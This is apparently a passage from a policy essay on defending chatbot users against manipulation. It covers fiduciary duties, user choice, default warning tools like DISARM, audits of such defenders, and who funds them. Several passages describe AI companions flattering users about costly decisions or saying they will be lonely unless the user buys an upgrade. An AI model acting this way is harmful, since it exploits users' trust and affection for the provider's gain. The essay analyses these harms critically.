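- People who enter a fiduciary relationship normally understand its main terms. Surveys suggest that more than two thirds of Facebook's users don't even know that it classifies their interests and traits.
- The protection from First Amendment challenges is probably illusory, given the Supreme Court's recent decisions on free speech.

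Khan and Pozen's larger worry is that a fiduciary duty would make people complacent. They trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, and fear that lawmakers who adopted the duty would neglect both.

The comparison with doctors fits chatbots better than social networks. A chatbot gives individual advice about debts or symptoms and often needs personal details to do that well. The point about consent still applies, since users can't agree to a hidden goal.

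The conflict with shareholders' interests is harder to dismiss. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that critics consider the model incompatible with Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies. But directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a statute could limit that pursuit by imposing a duty to users, much as safety rules do. Companies would still have a reason to interpret the duty as narrowly as they could, and that pressure is likely to be stronger where advertisers pay for the service than where users do.

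Other scholars defend a looser version of the information fiduciary idea. Daniel Solove complains on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally", since he had meant to adapt fiduciary law, not apply it directly. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, from the same symposium, noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary and argued that the idea's value was as a framework for legislation.

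Balkin suggested that legislation offer companies tax incentives or legal immunities if they volunteered for the duty, and he and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard later proposed exempting volunteers from state privacy regulation. For manipulation, such an exchange could hurt users, because a state that gave up a specific ban on guilt-tripping teenagers for a general promise of loyalty would find violations harder to prove.

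AI companies might also object that nobody can guarantee a model's loyalty. Owens and Law reply that a company that understands its model too poorly to ensure it acts in good faith has made a case against releasing it. If "ensure" means certainty, this standard would rule out nearly every current chatbot. A more workable duty would require reasonable care, such as testing for conflicts of interest and correcting those that appear. Human professionals can make mistakes without being disloyal, but they may not ignore a conflict they know about.

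### Protection as the user's own choice

Adults are entitled to make choices that other people consider foolish. A defence imposed by someone else replaces the user's judgement with the defender's, even when it works. Users should therefore decide whether they want protection and what kind.

This argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. Kapoor and colleagues raise the related concern that the training and guardrails that keep an AI agent safe also let a company control what ordinary users can do with it, whether or not the company's rules are legitimate.

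The objection to letting users decide on their own protection is that manipulation damages their capacity to choose. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that warnings are for gullible people, it has partly caused that person's decision to switch them off. A user may also sense the pressure without understanding it. One person who tried an early version of DISARM described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

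Mill thought that a passer-by could pull back someone who didn't know a bridge was unsafe if there was no time to warn them, since that person didn't want to fall into the river. He thought that someone who knew about the danger should normally be free to cross. This reasoning supports a compulsory warning more readily than a compulsory filter, and DISARM's single compulsory notice is consistent with it.

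Warnings don't necessarily make people doubt themselves. Smith and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, with or without DISARM. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show that either group's confidence was justified.

A retired man might pay for a companion chatbot that praises his poems, and enjoy the praise even though he knows the chatbot is software that would praise almost anything. If he doesn't rely on the chatbot to judge the poems, it isn't bypassing his own judgement of them. A law that forced it to be candid would take away a harmless pleasure.

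The case changes if he asks the companion whether to pay a publisher £4,000 to print the poems. He now needs an honest opinion, and people easily mistake flattery for one. His earlier choice of a flattering character doesn't show that he wants flattery about a contract. The provider could train the companion to stay warm but answer frankly when money, health or safety is at stake. It could also let him choose frankness in advance, when he isn't hoping for a particular answer.

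A user who chooses an AI companion hasn't agreed to let the company exploit his affection. If the companion says it will be lonely unless he buys an upgrade, the company is using the relationship to get a payment he might otherwise refuse. A ban on that tactic would protect his choice of companion.

It is harder to know what to do if months of conversation have created the user's wish for flattery. A provider could ask the user about it after a week away from the app, but the answer might not settle the matter, because people keep habits they regret and also sincerely come to like new things. A preference isn't false just because a product helped to form it. Stronger intervention needs further evidence that the user can no longer weigh the choice, such as a delusion or a threat to their life.

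### The burden of defending oneself

Users need attention, some knowledge of how AI works, and sometimes money to defend themselves against manipulation. Some have far less of these than others, and the same loss does more damage to someone with no savings. Leaving defence to users therefore puts the heaviest burden on those least able to carry it. Washington State's legislature accepts a version of this argument for minors, and China's regulators accept one for users in general.

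The early trial of DISARM suggests that the burden on users is considerable even for those who should find it light. The 12 participants were between 22 and 35, all had or were studying for a degree, and half used AI assistants every day. Yet they rarely used DISARM's side panel. A tool that is too much work for these users is unlikely to suit someone who is ill, frightened or new to chatbots.

Defenders of user-side tools can reply that a tool may be free and on by default. Users then don't have to find, pay for or install it. Those who dislike it can switch it off, which also answers most of the objection to paternalism.

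A default setting still leaves some inequality. Google's scam detection is free, but the version for phone calls works only on certain phones. If a detector raises many false alarms, turning it on by default would also impose them on everyone, including people who don't know how to turn it off. Defaults therefore suit narrow tools with a good record, such as a check on whether a bank really placed a call. A general monitor like the warden, which also spoiled good advice, would need to become much more accurate before it was made a default.

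Free warnings meant to ease the burden on vulnerable users could even hurt them in court. If a victim sued, the company could argue that the victim carelessly dismissed a warning. In the few American states that still use a rule called contributory negligence, victims generally recover nothing if they were even partly at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses a story about a fake kidnapping to test whether mock jurors adjust their findings of fault to avoid that result. Legislators could protect victims by providing that ignoring an automated warning doesn't count as fault.

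### Who checks the defender

As Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn, any defender that tells people when to be suspicious has influence over them. Its maker may be careless, biased or willing to sell that influence, so users need some reason to trust it. An auditor could provide that reason, but users would then need a reason to trust the auditor too.

No single safeguard removes the problem, but several can make cheating harder to hide.

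| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open code and model weights | Secret instructions to favour a sponsor | Biases from training, which nobody can simply read in the weights |
| On-device processing | A company collecting records of users' weaknesses | Biased warnings |
| Independent audits | Warnings that favour a brand or group | Changes made after the audit |
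| Competition | Users being stuck with a defender they distrust | Bias that users don't notice |
| Separation from advertising | The most obvious commercial reason to cheat | Political pressure and honest mistakes |

Auditing works better when the defender's model is public and runs on the user's device, because the auditor can test the same file that the user has. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and the device can check that its copy matches. If the defender runs on a company's servers, users can't make this check, and the company could show one model to the auditor and use another for customers.

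Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials that could certify an agent's loyalty to its user. Users could then tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold such credentials. Whoever issued the credentials would become powerful. The paper considers a similar worry about clearinghouses, the independent bodies that would check transactions between agents. It argues that they would not become new platforms, because platforms gain their power by combining many functions and a clearinghouse would perform only one. By the same reasoning, whoever defends users should do little else. A monitor that also sold insurance or ran a shop would have more reasons to mislead its users.

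An auditor that the defender chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. It could also require the test conversations to be public, so that a newspaper or consumer group could repeat the audit. This would settle who checks the auditors well enough for practical purposes, because no auditor has to be perfectly honest if enough people can catch a dishonest one and those people don't all depend on the same source of money.

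### Who would pay

Subscriptions would keep a defender financially dependent on its users, but they would exclude many who most need it. Advertising would make the defender free to use but would recreate the conflict of interest. Other funding sources avoid these two problems, but each has problems of its own.

Public money could pay for defenders. Sanders and Schneier suggest that American states could tax AI companies to recover some of the costs these companies impose on the public, citing Maryland's tax on digital advertising as a precedent. They would spend the money on public services such as schools, health care and job training, but a state could also spend some of it on defenders. A 1 per cent levy on ChatGPT's advertising revenue would raise $10 million a year at August's rate of $1 billion a year. A government that controlled a defender's budget might press it to flag the government's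 critics, so the money would have to go to a body that ministers could not direct.

Charities and public institutions could also share the work. Sanders and Schneier point to nonprofit groups such as AllenAI and EleutherAI, which build open tools that people can run themselves, and to public AI projects in Singapore, Indonesia and Switzerland. Building a defender on one of these models would avoid the cost of training a new one. Testing and updates would still need funding, and grants often run out.

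Banks and insurers have a commercial reason to pay for defenses against manipulation when they bear the cost of fraud. But they might tolerate too many false alarms, since blocking an honest payment costs them less than refunding a fraudulent one. They would also gain little from protecting a lonely user from a clingy AI companion, because that harm doesn't cost them money.
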